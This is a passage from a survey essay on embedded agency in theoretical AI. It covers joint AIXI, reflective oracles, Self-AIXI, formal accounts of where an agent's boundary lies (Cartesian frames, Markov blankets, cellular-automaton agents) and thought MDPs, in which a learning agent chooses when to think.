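Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't solve this. Meulemans and colleagues consider two players who each hold a list of strategies the other might use. Suppose the first player's best strategy is not on the second player's list, so we add it. The second player's beliefs have now changed, so its best strategy may change to one missing from the first player's list. If we add that, the first player's best strategy may change too. The problem is to find a set of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that set. Game theorists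 call this the grain of truth problem, after a 1993 paper by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer.

### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to put AIXI into its world is to have its hypotheses predict its actions as well as its percepts (its observations and rewards). In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) remark that people usually assumed this would fail, but that nobody seemed to have analysed it in detail. Their "joint AIXI" treats its history of alternating actions and percepts as one sequence and weighs all the programs that could have generated it. It then predicts which percepts would probably follow each action and uses these predictions to plan.

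This makes the agent's own actions evidence about the world. Suppose two programs are equally likely. In the first, the agent presses left with probability 0.9, and the next reward is 1 whichever button it presses. In the second, it presses left with probability 0.1, and the reward is 0 either way. An agent that reasoned like AIXI would expect a reward of 0.5 from either button. But joint AIXI becomes 90% confident that it is in the first program if it presses left, and only 10% confident if it presses right. It therefore expects 0.9 from the left button and 0.1 from the right, and presses left. Joe would reason the same way if he took up athletics to make it less likely that he had inherited his father's disease. Wyeth and Hutter describe joint AIXI as following a kind of evidential decision theory.

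Wyeth and Hutter's main negative result is about one of the simplest possible environments, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and its reward is the number it chose. They prove that, for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never securely learns this rule. At infinitely many steps, the probability it gives to the correct reward falls short of 1 by more than some fixed amount. If that probability were 0.9 at each of these steps, then after 50 of them joint AIXI would have given the actual series of rewards a probability of at most about 0.005, and this figure would keep falling towards 0. AIXI avoids this problem because "copy the action" is a short program, so the probability it gives to the actual series of rewards never falls below a fixed positive number.

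Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities joint AIXI assigns to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. A normalised version rescales them to add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this version eventually predicts every deterministic environment correctly, whatever actions the agent takes.

Together, the two theorems show that joint AIXI's lasting uncertainty along the bad sequences is about whether there will be a next reward at all. It can't be about whether that reward is 0 or 1, because the normalised version learns the copying rule even along those sequences. For example, joint AIXI might give the correct reward a probability of 0.6, the wrong one 0.001, and the remaining 0.399 to the history ending there. Normalising raises the 0.6 to 0.998. Meulemans and colleagues suggest reading such missing probability as the chance that the universe, including the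 agent, ceases to exist, which would mean that joint AIXI keeps giving that outcome a substantial probability.

The normalised version's guarantee does not cover environments that involve chance, such as a slot machine. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to such environments, but the question is open.

It is also unclear whether the failure would ever affect joint AIXI in practice. The agent's actions come from a maximisation that none of its own programs can carry out, so its hypotheses do not include the process that generates its history. Wyeth and Hutter could find no useful guarantee about the resulting actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions instead of the agent. All the bad sequences are uncomputable, so an agent that always chose 1, which earns the most reward available, would never produce one. Nobody has shown that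 joint AIXI's own policy leads it into a bad sequence, or that it learns to behave well in reasonable environments. The theorem rules out a guarantee for all possible actions, which is weaker than showing that the agent fails.

Wyeth and Hutter also describe a variant that turns each joint program into a rule for predicting percepts from actions, and scores the rules only by how well they predict percepts. The variant gives every series of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI does, up to a constant factor, so in total its predictions are never much worse than AIXI's. They find it fascinating because it seems to give some weight to both causal and evidential reasoning while scoring both by the causal standard.

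### Reflective oracles

Another approach is to enlarge the set of hypotheses until the agent fits inside it. Computer scientists often study uncomputable problems by imagining an oracle, a device that answers questions no program can answer. An ordinary oracle doesn't help here, because it can't answer questions about machines that use it. Those questions require a stronger oracle, which has the same limitation, and so on without end.

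In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that use the same oracle. A typical question is whether a given machine will output a given symbol with probability above p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The random answers prevent contradictions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) repeats an example from the 2015 paper, in which a machine queries the oracle about which of two symbols the machine itself is more likely to output, and then outputs the other one. If the oracle always named the same symbol, the machine would always output the other, and the oracle would be wrong. The only consistent oracle names each symbol half the time. The machine then outputs each symbol half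 the time, so neither answer is wrong. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some oracle is consistent for all machines at once.

Reflective AIXI weighs every environment that a machine with a reflective oracle can generate. Such a machine can also run reflective AIXI, so the agent's hypotheses include worlds containing other agents like it, which restores realizability. Wyeth and colleagues use the same idea to solve the grain of truth problem. Their set of strategies includes every computable strategy and also best replies to beliefs about the set.

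When players know the game and play it repeatedly, those with suitable beliefs about this set come close to a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategy. In matching pennies, if they care little about later rounds, they end up choosing almost as if each were tossing a fair coin, although nothing in their design requires them to randomise. A similar result holds for players who don't know the game, or even that other players exist, provided they use Thompson sampling. Each player draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again.

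Earlier theorems had seemed to rule this out. John Nachbar proved that no set of strategies can meet four natural-looking conditions in games like matching pennies. One condition is that for every randomised strategy in the set, the set also contains a deterministic counterpart that only takes actions the randomised one was reasonably likely to take. Some randomised strategies in the oracle-based set have no such counterpart, so the set doesn't meet this condition.

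The weak point is that every player has to use the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and when a machine never finishes, an oracle can fill in the missing probabilities fairly freely. Players who share one therefore already agree on a great deal. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people playing games, but more sensible for a single agent that predicts itself and, more speculatively, for members of a common culture.

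Reflective AIXI extends the standard model to worlds that can contain other agents, including agents that reason about it. It still treats its own policy as separate from the world and interacts with the world through actions and percepts.

### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans by assuming it will always choose the best action later. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead predicts what it will do later. It has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. At each step, it takes the action with the best expected result, assuming it will then act as it predicts.

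At first, Self-AIXI in effect plans only one step ahead, but its foresight can grow. As it learns to predict that it will also plan one step ahead next time, its choices begin to reflect two steps of planning, then three, and so on. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to programs that search a tree of possible moves and then train a model to imitate the results, so that later searches can be narrower.

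Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI comes to plan as well as AIXI under certain conditions. One condition is that Self-AIXI's hypotheses about itself include its own policy, but Catt and colleagues gave no example of a set of policies that meets this condition. Wyeth and colleagues constructed such a set in 2025 using a reflective oracle, and Meulemans and colleagues reported a similar construction the same year.

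Another condition is that the agent doesn't misjudge too badly what would happen if it departed from its usual behaviour. Catt and colleagues expected this to hold except in some exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues proved that it can fail even when hypotheses are weighted by simplicity. They show that for any fixed number of planning steps, there is a computable environment in which the agent never learns to plan optimally, although its own policy is among its hypotheses. The proof relies on a specially chosen universal computer, which determines which programs count as short, so it rules out a general guarantee but leaves open how the agent would do with a more ordinary choice. Meulemans and colleagues also show that an agent avoids the problem if it plans further ahead as time goes on and makes smaller and smaller errors.

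Self-AIXI partly drops the assumption that the agent is absent from its own model. It can represent the reason for taking the bus to the party, because its hypotheses about itself can include policies that choose badly after four drinks. But it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, updating the first only on its actions and the second only on its percepts. The theorems also concern an agent whose actual decision rule never changes, even when it drinks.

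### Programs that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their agents' hypotheses are "universes", programs that generate the agent's actions and percepts together, as in joint AIXI. These programs can also consult an oracle, which lets the hypotheses include universes that contain the agent itself. When they do, the agent's predictions about itself and everything else converge on the truth.

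One version uses a reflective oracle. Another uses a reflective universal inductor, a prediction rule that averages over programs that can consult that same rule. Unlike a reflective oracle, the inductor doesn't fill in probabilities for programs that never finish. The tradeoff is that all agents must start with the same prior beliefs, and each can consult the rule only a limited number of times before it acts, so it can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

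These agents can treat their own behaviour as evidence about others like them. Suppose an agent's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, and the world contains a copy of it. A program describing both might take only about 1,050 bits, because it can reuse the same code, whereas two unrelated policies of that length would take about 2,000. Favouring short programs therefore means favouring universes in which agents resemble each other. Meulemans and colleagues prove that beliefs based on such a preference always link the agent's policy to its environment, whichever universal computer defines simplicity.

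In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, an agent of this kind cooperates because it expects the copy to make the same choice. Meulemans and colleagues argue that embedded agents should reason this way, since their choices are events within the universe and not interventions from outside. This argument is unlikely to persuade a two-boxer such as Lewis, who could agree that choices are events in the world and still care only about what those choices cause.

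An agent that treats its own actions as evidence can also become trapped. It may believe that departing from its usual behaviour would show that it lives in a universe with very low rewards, so it never departs from it and never finds out whether the belief is true. Similarly, Demski and Garrabrant's agent never takes the right-hand path because doing so would suggest that it was insane. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy in any deterministic environment, some beliefs of this kind make that policy look best.

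Random exploration can get an agent out of the trap. Agents that use Thompson sampling come to act optimally in the long run, but Meulemans and colleagues warn that exploring can also leave an agent unable to act. The theorem still holds for an agent that drops an anvil on itself while exploring, because once it can no longer affect anything, every policy is equally good and so counts as optimal.

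Programs that generate actions and percepts together also weaken the Cartesian boundary. A hidden variable in the program can change what the agent does next without the agent observing anything, as a mushroom eaten unknowingly might. The percepts can also depend on whatever produces the agent's actions, so a program could include Newcomb's predictor. But the version that plans without a limit ignores its predictions about itself when it plans, and chooses its future actions as freely as AIXI does.

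### The agent as bits on a tape

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012 with "space-time embedded intelligence". They proposed several degrees of embeddedness. In the most extreme, the agent is a set of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. It has no reserved channels for actions and percepts. The universe can overwrite its bits like any others, and its thinking takes up steps of the universe's computation. The table compares this model with the others.

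| Model | Is thinking free? | Cartesian boundary | Is the agent in its own model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Yes | Intact | No |
| Reflective AIXI | Yes | Intact | Other agents like it are |
| Self-AIXI | Yes | Intact | Yes, but apart from the world |
| Joint AIXI | Yes | Loosened in its hypotheses | Its actions are, but not the rule that produces them |
| Agents with universes as hypotheses | Yes | Loosened in their hypotheses | Yes, as part of the world |
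| Bits on a tape | No | Gone | Only if the bits encode such a model |

Wyeth and Hutter accept that the extreme model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. They state this as an opinion and don't try to prove it. Their doubt is plausible, since ranking sets of bits by how well things turn out doesn't show whether the best set predicts, plans or has beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant object that the ranking needs a superintelligent designer outside the universe who chooses which bits to place in it, and an embedded agent cannot take that point of view.

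Like Orseau and Ring's model, Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality ranks whole programs from outside. They obtained definite answers, such as the best order for three routines, by fixing a particular machine and kind of task. This suggests that Orseau and Ring's model could become useful if someone added similar assumptions. As it stands, the model mainly describes what a theory of embedded agents would have to cover.

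### Unlimited computation

Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective AIXI, partly because at least one reflective oracle is "limit-computable", meaning that a program can output a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. Reflective AIXI can therefore be approximated by a program that improves the longer it runs. Their main criticism is that reflective AIXI still models an agent with unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

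This criticism seems right. A limit-computable answer comes with no sign that the guesses have settled, so a program can't use the result to decide when to stop thinking and act, which is what the theory of metareasoning is about. And an agent that already knows everything its beliefs imply gains nothing from a faster processor, so a theory of such agents can't explain why a real agent would want one.

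An idealisation can be useful even if nobody can run it. Demski and Garrabrant compare themselves to a theoretical computer scientist whose abstract model helps explain programs that people do run. They object to AIXI because embedded agents have to solve problems that differ in kind from the one AIXI solves. Reflective oracles address one of these problems, how to reason about agents as complex as oneself, but not how to decide what to work out when there isn't time to work out everything.

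Other recent theorems about AIXI also don't address that problem. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a much wider range of goals. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent that predicts the total reward each action will lead to, without modelling its environment. Kim and Lee prove that in the long run this agent comes within any chosen margin of optimal behaviour. Previously, this had been proved only for agents that model their environments. Both papers keep the usual exchange of actions and percepts.

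Meulemans and colleagues observe that further explicit reasoning would be redundant for an agent with a perfect reflective inductor, because its predictions already take everything into account. They expect explicit reasoning to help real systems such as language models, whose predictions are imperfect, because it adds computation, though no new observations. Their theorems cover only the ideal agent, for which a thought action could never be worth taking.

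## Formal accounts of where the boundary lies

Proving something about an agent requires first deciding which parts of a system belong to it. Jiang gives an example in which this decision changes what a theorem guarantees about a program but not how the program behaves.

The program faces one of two equally likely situations, A and B. It has a single action, which gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. Some processing step between the world and the program's prediction makes the two situations indistinguishable, so the program predicts a reward of 0.5 in both.

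If we count the blurring step as part of the environment, the agent faces only one situation, which pays 1 half the time, and its prediction is exactly right. If we count the step as part of the agent, the agent faces two situations and is wrong by 0.5 in each. With unlimited data, a standard kind of theorem guarantees that the program's average reward in this example will be at least

v* − 2√ε

where v* is the best achievable average and ε is the average squared gap between the program's prediction and the true expected reward. With the first boundary, ε is 0 and the guarantee is 0.5. With the second, ε is 0.25 and the guarantee is 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5. The second guarantee is useless, because no reward in the problem is below 0. Wherever we draw the boundary, the program makes the same prediction, takes the same action and earns 0.5 on average.

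### What depends on the boundary

Programmers face this choice whenever they shrink the screen of a video game before passing it to a neural network, since the shrinking could count as part of the game or part of the player. The learning algorithms that Jiang studies don't depend on the choice. They use states only to look up their own predictions, which are the same wherever the boundary is. The average return of a fixed policy doesn't depend on it either, because anyone can measure it by running the policy many times. But the value of a state, the optimal policy and the best achievable return can all change with the boundary.

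The optimal policy can change, as in a game that ends with a bet on whether a coin landed heads. The player's earlier moves set the chance of heads, between 50% and 100%. A player who can't see the coin should bet on heads and use the earlier moves to make heads as likely as possible. A player who can see the coin wins every time, so her earlier moves don't matter. Jiang uses a case with this structure to show that demonstrations by an optimal player can be useless to a learner who observes less. At the extreme, a modeller can put every future random number into the environment's state, so that nothing happens by chance and the optimal policy is that of an agent that knows every outcome in advance.

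Data can't always show which description is right. If a program never meets exactly the same situation twice, it can't distinguish a world of fair coin tosses from one in which fine details determine every outcome. Jiang's remedy is to state a theorem's assumptions only in terms of averages that don't depend on the boundary. The guarantee in the example is then 0.5 under either description. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality also doesn't depend on where inside a program the agent begins, because it ranks whole programs.

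Some researchers draw the boundary where it suits their experiment. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) treats the camera through which an agent views the world as part of the environment in order to compare agents with different cameras on the same task.

Jiang's boundaries all lie at different points along a single chain of processing, and everything that reaches the program has to pass through that chain. The results therefore apply to systems that already have a well-defined input channel, and don't show that a brain or a data centre has one.

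### Moving the boundary inward

If the boundary between agent and environment can move, a defender of the standard model can answer the critics by drawing it around the part of the mind that chooses thought actions and treating the rest as an internal environment.

Catt, Hutter and Veness (2021) work out a version of this in detail in *Reinforcement Learning with Information-Theoretic Actuation*. Their agent chooses only bits, one at a time, and a decoder turns the sequence of bits into an outward action. The decoder uses a model of which actions are likely and gives likely actions short codes. In their chess example, they trained this model on grandmaster games. After the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, the agent can play a standard pawn move by choosing 1 and then 0, whereas an odd knight move takes 15 bits. Catt and colleagues compare choosing the bits to a period of private deliberation.

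The state of the internal environment consists of the outside environment's state and the bits chosen so far. Each new bit is added to this list, with a reward of 0, until one completes an action. The action then goes to the outside environment, which responds as usual. Catt and colleagues prove that the completing bit has the same value in the internal environment as the finished action has in the outside one. If the outside environment is an MDP, the internal one is too, so every method for solving MDPs also applies to the internal steps.

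This covers much of what the critics want, because each bit is a thought action. A modeller could also penalize each bit, as theorists of metareasoning penalize computations.

However, the equivalence depends on the outside state not changing until the agent completes an action, and on the bits before that causing no delay. If each bit took time and reduced the eventual reward by 10%, the pawn move would keep 81% of its value and the knight move about 21%, so the internal and outside values would no longer match. Catt and colleagues acknowledge that handling discounting in general raises technical difficulties.

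The defender can give up the equivalence and write a larger MDP in which the outside world changes with each thought. Each bit might, for example, carry a 1% chance that someone notices the agent hesitating and acts on it. This is a legitimate MDP, and it can represent many of the ways in which thoughts leak. But moving the boundary inward applies the old assumptions to a smaller agent. As with Sutton and Barto's mental actions, whatever chooses the bits still works instantly, uses no resources, and cannot be damaged by any event in either environment. The model also still cannot represent a predictor that responds to the agent's policy before the first bit.

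Engineers also move the boundary outward. *EnvACE* (2026) describes a way of training AI agents in which the model produces its own observations, a job the standard loop gives to the environment. After choosing an action, such as a call to a software tool, the model predicts the response and bases its next decision on that prediction. Later, it can simulate several actions this way before performing the most promising one.

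### Four conditions and a thermostat

Jiang takes for granted that there is an agent and asks where it begins. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on a frame, meaning a set of choices that someone has to make before looking for agents. They start from four conditions that a system must meet to have agency:

- **It has a boundary.** We can draw the line around a thermostat in several places. It might include the heater, for example, or only the sensor and switch.
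- **It is the source of its own actions.** A bird that flaps its wings meets this condition, and a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not. The verdict depends on which causes we include in our model.
- **It has a goal.** Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°. We need some further principle to tell us which goals are meaningful.
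- **It adapts its behaviour to pursue the goal.** A working thermostat responds to the temperature, but always by the same rule. It is adaptive if any change in output counts, and not if only a change in the rule does.

The third condition is especially loose. Any behaviour is consistent with complete indifference, because a system that gains nothing from any outcome has no reason to prefer one action to another. Researchers who try to infer goals from behaviour therefore have to add a principle, such as a preference for simple goals.

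Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument. They don't define a frame mathematically or prove that agency depends on one, and they leave open how to choose a frame. They mention one option, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we should treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so is useful. A good frame would then be one that helps us predict or explain what the system does.

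### A causal test

For the second condition, Abel and colleagues draw on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is a 90% chance that some cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. If it goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

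0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse goes left, its chance of finding the cheese is 0.3, so it should go right. Suppose experimenters then move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches sides, its choice depended on where the choice would lead.

Experiments can also separate the mouse's goal from its means. If the experimenters stop the mouse's final position from affecting whether it gets cheese, the mouse no longer adjusts to changes in the ice, because its position mattered only as a way of getting the cheese.

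Kenton and colleagues prove that, given certain assumptions, a series of such experiments correctly identifies every decision and goal in a system. The two most demanding assumptions are that the experimenters can change each mechanism as needed, and that the agents learn of every change and respond optimally. Few people or animals would meet the second assumption.

A thermostat on its own fails the test because, if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But if the designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that produced it passes. The same is true of most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The policy stops adapting once training ends, but the policy and its training process together would adapt.

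### Is the boundary arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues call the choices that make up a frame arbitrary, and Kenton and colleagues accept that their test depends on which variables the modeller includes. Once those choices are made, an answer can still be wrong. A train's speed depends on whether you measure it from the platform or from another train, but either measurement can be mistaken. Once we have fixed the variables, experiments can show whether a system adapts. The two verdicts about the thermostat are compatible because one is about the device and the other is about the device and its designers.

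Some frames also lead to false conclusions. In many reinforcement-learning programs, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor takes the action with the highest prediction. If the model includes all the variables, Kenton and colleagues' test finds two agents, an actor whose goal is a high prediction and a critic whose goal is an accurate one. If the model leaves out the critic's workings, the test finds a single agent whose goal is reward. Both descriptions are accurate, but a modeller who included all the variables and treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence its reward.

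So the boundary depends on what a modeller wants to know, though the facts limit which boundaries are useful. The comparison with trains fails in one respect, because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and Abel and colleagues give no similar rules for agency.

### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, provide some rules of this kind. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of possible states of the environment, and a function that gives the world that results from each pair. It is therefore a table, and one world can have many such tables, each dividing it into agent and environment in a different way. In one of their examples, a driver chooses between two roads:

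| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | Late, no view | On time, no view | On time, good view |
| Highway | On time, no view | On time, no view | On time, no view |

Each world also includes the road and the weather, which the headings give.

The table has no channels for observations or actions, but in a longer version of the theory, Garrabrant derives their equivalents from the pattern of entries. The driver can ensure a fact if at least one row guarantees it, and prevent it if at least one row rules it out. She controls the fact if she can do both. She can ensure she is on time by taking the highway, but she can't prevent it, because the seaside road is slow only in rain. So she controls which road she takes but not whether she is on time.

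She observes a fact if, for any two of her options, she has another option that follows the first when the fact is true and the second when it is false. In the table above, she can't observe whether it is raining. If she looks out of the window before choosing, the table gains two rows:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway if it rains, otherwise seaside | On time, no view | On time, no view | On time, good view |
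| Seaside if it rains, otherwise highway | Late, no view | On time, no view | On time, no view |

The first of these is at least as good as every other option in any weather.

Garrabrant proves that no agent can both control and observe the same fact, as long as the environment has at least one possible state. If the driver could observe whether she takes the highway, she would have the self-contradictory option "take the seaside road if I take the highway, and the highway if I don't". This result is close to Spohn's and Levi's view that people can't predict what they are deciding. But the theorem is about options, not beliefs, so it doesn't settle whether the driver can have a probability for taking the highway.

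Garrabrant and colleagues treat two frames as equivalent if they differ only in duplicate rows or columns, and they show how to convert a frame from a fine description of the world to a coarser one. This helps clarify when a thought is a separate act. Suppose the driver can choose the highway immediately or after agonising over it. If the worlds in the table include only roads, weather, arrival times and views, the two options have identical rows and count as one. If the worlds also include what her passenger notices, the rows differ. A private thought with no effect on the outcome is therefore not a separate option under the coarse description, but it may become one under a finer description.

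The choice of columns can matter as much. The usual table for Newcomb's problem, which favours taking both boxes, has a column for each possible content of the opaque box. If the predictor is perfect, a one-boxer could instead use a single column for the predictor's method, with entries of $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking two. Both tables are valid Cartesian frames, so the theory can represent the dispute but can't resolve it.

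The theory also covers some changes in the agent. A driver who has promised to take the seaside road has only one row left, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe her as a subagent of the driver she was before promising. Within any one frame, however, the agent is separate from its environment and chooses freely, without using any resources. Nobody can use the theory alone to find the agents in a brain or a neural network, because someone has to supply the options first.

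### Boundaries that noise creates

Other researchers look for the boundary in the structure of the world. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, starts with a laptop running a short program that prints the number 63. Billions of voltages change inside the laptop, but noise in the air, cables and other material wipes out almost all of this detail before it can affect anything far away. The user can see the number but not what any particular transistor did.

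Wentworth defines a laptop's output as the summary of its state that is relevant to distant things, and its input as the summary of distant things that is relevant to the laptop. For an agent, these summaries are its actions and observations. On this account, the Cartesian boundary exists in a high-level description of the world but not in a description of every atom.

Engineers try to maintain this boundary by designing hardware and software so that little besides the intended output gets out. When something else does, they say that the abstraction leaks. The assumption that thoughts affect the world only through actions therefore holds to a degree that people can measure. Oddly, this also means that an agent may not know its own observations exactly, because noise separates it from what it observes.

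The account still depends on a choice, because what counts as far away varies with the instruments people use. For someone with a probe on the chip, the voltages are part of the output.

### Markov blankets

A more exact criterion comes from statistics. A set of variables is a Markov blanket between two other sets if, once you know the state of the blanket, learning about one set tells you nothing more about the other. With i for the internal states, e for the external states and b for the blanket, the condition is

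P(i, e | b) = P(i | b) × P(e | b)

The free energy principle, a theory of perception and action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, uses Markov blankets to define what separates a thing from its surroundings. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) gives the example of a bacterium. Its ribosomes and other contents are internal states, the surrounding fluid is external, and the blanket includes the cell membrane and possibly the flagella, the whip-like tails it swims with. Blanket states are sensory if the environment acts on them directly, and active if it doesn't. We can therefore attribute something like observations and actions to the bacterium without assuming that it is an agent.

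Philosophers have used the idea to argue about where minds end. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2021) conclude in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* that minds have nested boundaries, some of which include objects in the environment. Jakob Hohwy uses the same mathematics to argue that perception and action separate the mind from the world. The formal condition evidently leaves much of the choice of boundary to the user.

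*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) reports critics' objections that many systems have more than one Markov blanket, that finding a blanket requires substantial modelling decisions, and that the idea doesn't suit things that constantly exchange matter with their surroundings, such as flames and organisms. The paper answers that earlier work assumed static blankets, and that a blanket should be able to move and change its material over time.

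Feedback between an agent and its environment can also prevent a Markov blanket from forming between them. According to *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022), the concept comes from networks without loops, where a simple rule identifies the blanket from the connections. Proponents of the free energy principle assumed that a boundary would arise in a similar way whenever the inside and outside have no direct connection. But perception and action form a loop, which can carry traces of the past. If a neighbour knocks on a door and walks away, the neighbour and the person inside both remember the knock, although the door no longer shows any sign of it. Knowing the door's present state therefore doesn't make what is inside independent of what is outside.

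*One person's modus ponens* (2022) responds to critics who argue that the free energy principle can't apply to everything because some interesting systems have no Markov blanket. The paper accepts that the argument is valid but rejects its premise. Under the principle, a thing is by definition something with a blanket, so a system without one would not be distinct from its environment. The paper also cites work on "soft" blankets, which don't seal a system off completely. These replies defend the principle but don't help decide which of several candidate blankets is the boundary of a particular agent.

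### An agent inside a grid

Alex Lewandowski and colleagues, in *The World Is Bigger!*, start with an embedded agent and prove when it has a boundary. The "big world hypothesis" is the idea that the world is bigger than any agent in it, so an agent should keep learning rather than settle on a fixed solution.

One formal account uses a world that can run any computer program and in which the same local rule governs each small part. An example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. To predict a cell two steps ahead, you need to know the 24 cells around it, and to predict it ten steps ahead you need 440. The boundary of a region is the set of cells outside it that you need to know to predict the region.

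An agent in such a world is a finite set of cells, some for input, some for output and some for its internal state. The key condition is

bᵏ(Θ) = X

where Θ is the set of internal cells, X is the set of input cells, and bᵏ gives the boundary for predicting k steps ahead. If this holds for some k, the agent's internal state k steps later depends only on its present internal state and its inputs. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the agent is then equivalent to a policy with a memory, acting in an MDP whose state it can only partly observe. The standard model's loop thus follows from a condition on the world.

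The condition is less reassuring than it sounds, because anything that can touch the agent counts as an observation. In the Game of Life, any cell that touches the internal cells can affect them, so the inputs have to include the whole ring of cells around the internal state. If a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid, crashed into the agent and wrecked its workings, it would have to cross the ring first, so the crash would count as an observation. This broad definition is the only reason the falling anvil no longer contradicts the model.

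The condition also applies only to incoming influences. In the proof, the environment's state is the entire grid, including the agent's own cells. The agent's thoughts can therefore leak, because its internal cells can affect their neighbours without going through the output cells.

The limit on what the agent can do is easier to prove. A finite set of cells has finitely many configurations. An agent with ten internal cells, for example, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so if its inputs never change, it must return to an earlier configuration within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself forever. It could never print all the digits of π, which a program running on the unlimited grid could do. Adding cells raises the limit, but the world around the agent is always larger.

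To measure how well an agent keeps adapting, Lewandowski and colleagues define its interactivity as

K(future) − K(future | past)

where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's behaviour over some period, with or without its past behaviour as a starting point. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to 0, because its future is simple to begin with. An agent that tosses coins also scores close to 0, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complicated but follows from what came before. They prove that the highest achievable score rises with the agent's capacity.

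No program can compute K in general, so the experiments used prediction errors instead. The agent scored well when a predictor that kept learning did much better than a frozen copy of itself. If the predictor stops learning, the score falls to 0. The agent had no outside environment and received only its own previous actions as input, so its task was to keep producing behaviour that was new but learnable.

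Deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, continued to do this, and their actions formed a slowly changing wave. Their scores rose considerably with more layers and slightly with wider ones. A standard type of nonlinear network, which can represent far more functions, collapsed and produced actions with no predictable pattern.

The experiment is better evidence about which networks can keep learning than about embedded agents. The networks were not patterns in a grid, and the predictor was linear, which may have favoured linear policies. Lewandowski and colleagues' central claim is that interactivity measures an agent's ability to keep adapting, but they describe this claim as speculative.

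## Experiments with agents that can choose to think

In Catt and colleagues' model of private deliberation, every bit the agent chooses becomes part of an outward action. But when someone mutters "carry the one" while adding, the muttering is not part of the answer. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) ask why a program that learns only from reward would start producing thoughts of this kind, which bring no reward themselves and don't change the world. "Model-free" means that the program learns which actions lead to reward without building a model of the world to plan with. Yet the language model DeepSeek-R1 began to write out long reasoning when its developers rewarded it mainly for correct answers.

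### Thought MDPs

Hanna and Corrado extend the ordinary MDP. Alongside the state of the environment, s, their "thought MDP" has a thought state, τ, which describes the condition of the agent's mind. At each step, the policy takes in both s and τ and picks one action, which can be of either kind:

- An outward action changes s in the usual way and may bring a reward, while τ stays the same.
- A thought action changes τ by a fixed rule, while s stays the same and the reward is 0.

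Thought actions and environment actions each take one step, so thinking delays every later reward, and the discount factor γ reduces the value of those delayed rewards. In a language model, the thought state τ is the reasoning text so far, which nobody grades, and each further piece of reasoning is a thought action.

Thought states matter because the agent may behave differently in each one. An agent with two thought states contains two sub-policies and can switch between them by thinking. Hanna and Corrado assume that no reward is negative, since otherwise an agent might think just to delay a penalty.

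They prove that an optimal policy never thinks. Suppose an optimal policy thought for k steps in some state before acting. The world doesn't change while it thinks, so thinking only multiplies the value of everything that follows by γᵏ. An agent that took the same outward actions without the k thoughts would get the same rewards sooner and score higher, so the first policy can't have been optimal.

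In the model, a policy is like a table with an action for every combination of s and τ, and looking up an entry takes no time. The proof depends on this definition. The optimal table already has the right action everywhere, so thinking can help only an agent whose table is still wrong in places.

Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a corridor of ten squares that has a reward at the right-hand end. The agent initially always walks left in its first thought state and right in its second. It learns by policy iteration, which alternates between calculating how much reward the current policy would get from each state and switching to the actions that look best given those calculations. After one round, an agent in the first thought state has learned to change to the second and then walk right. After four rounds, it walks straight to the reward when it is close but still thinks first when it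 is far away, and after ten rounds it never thinks.

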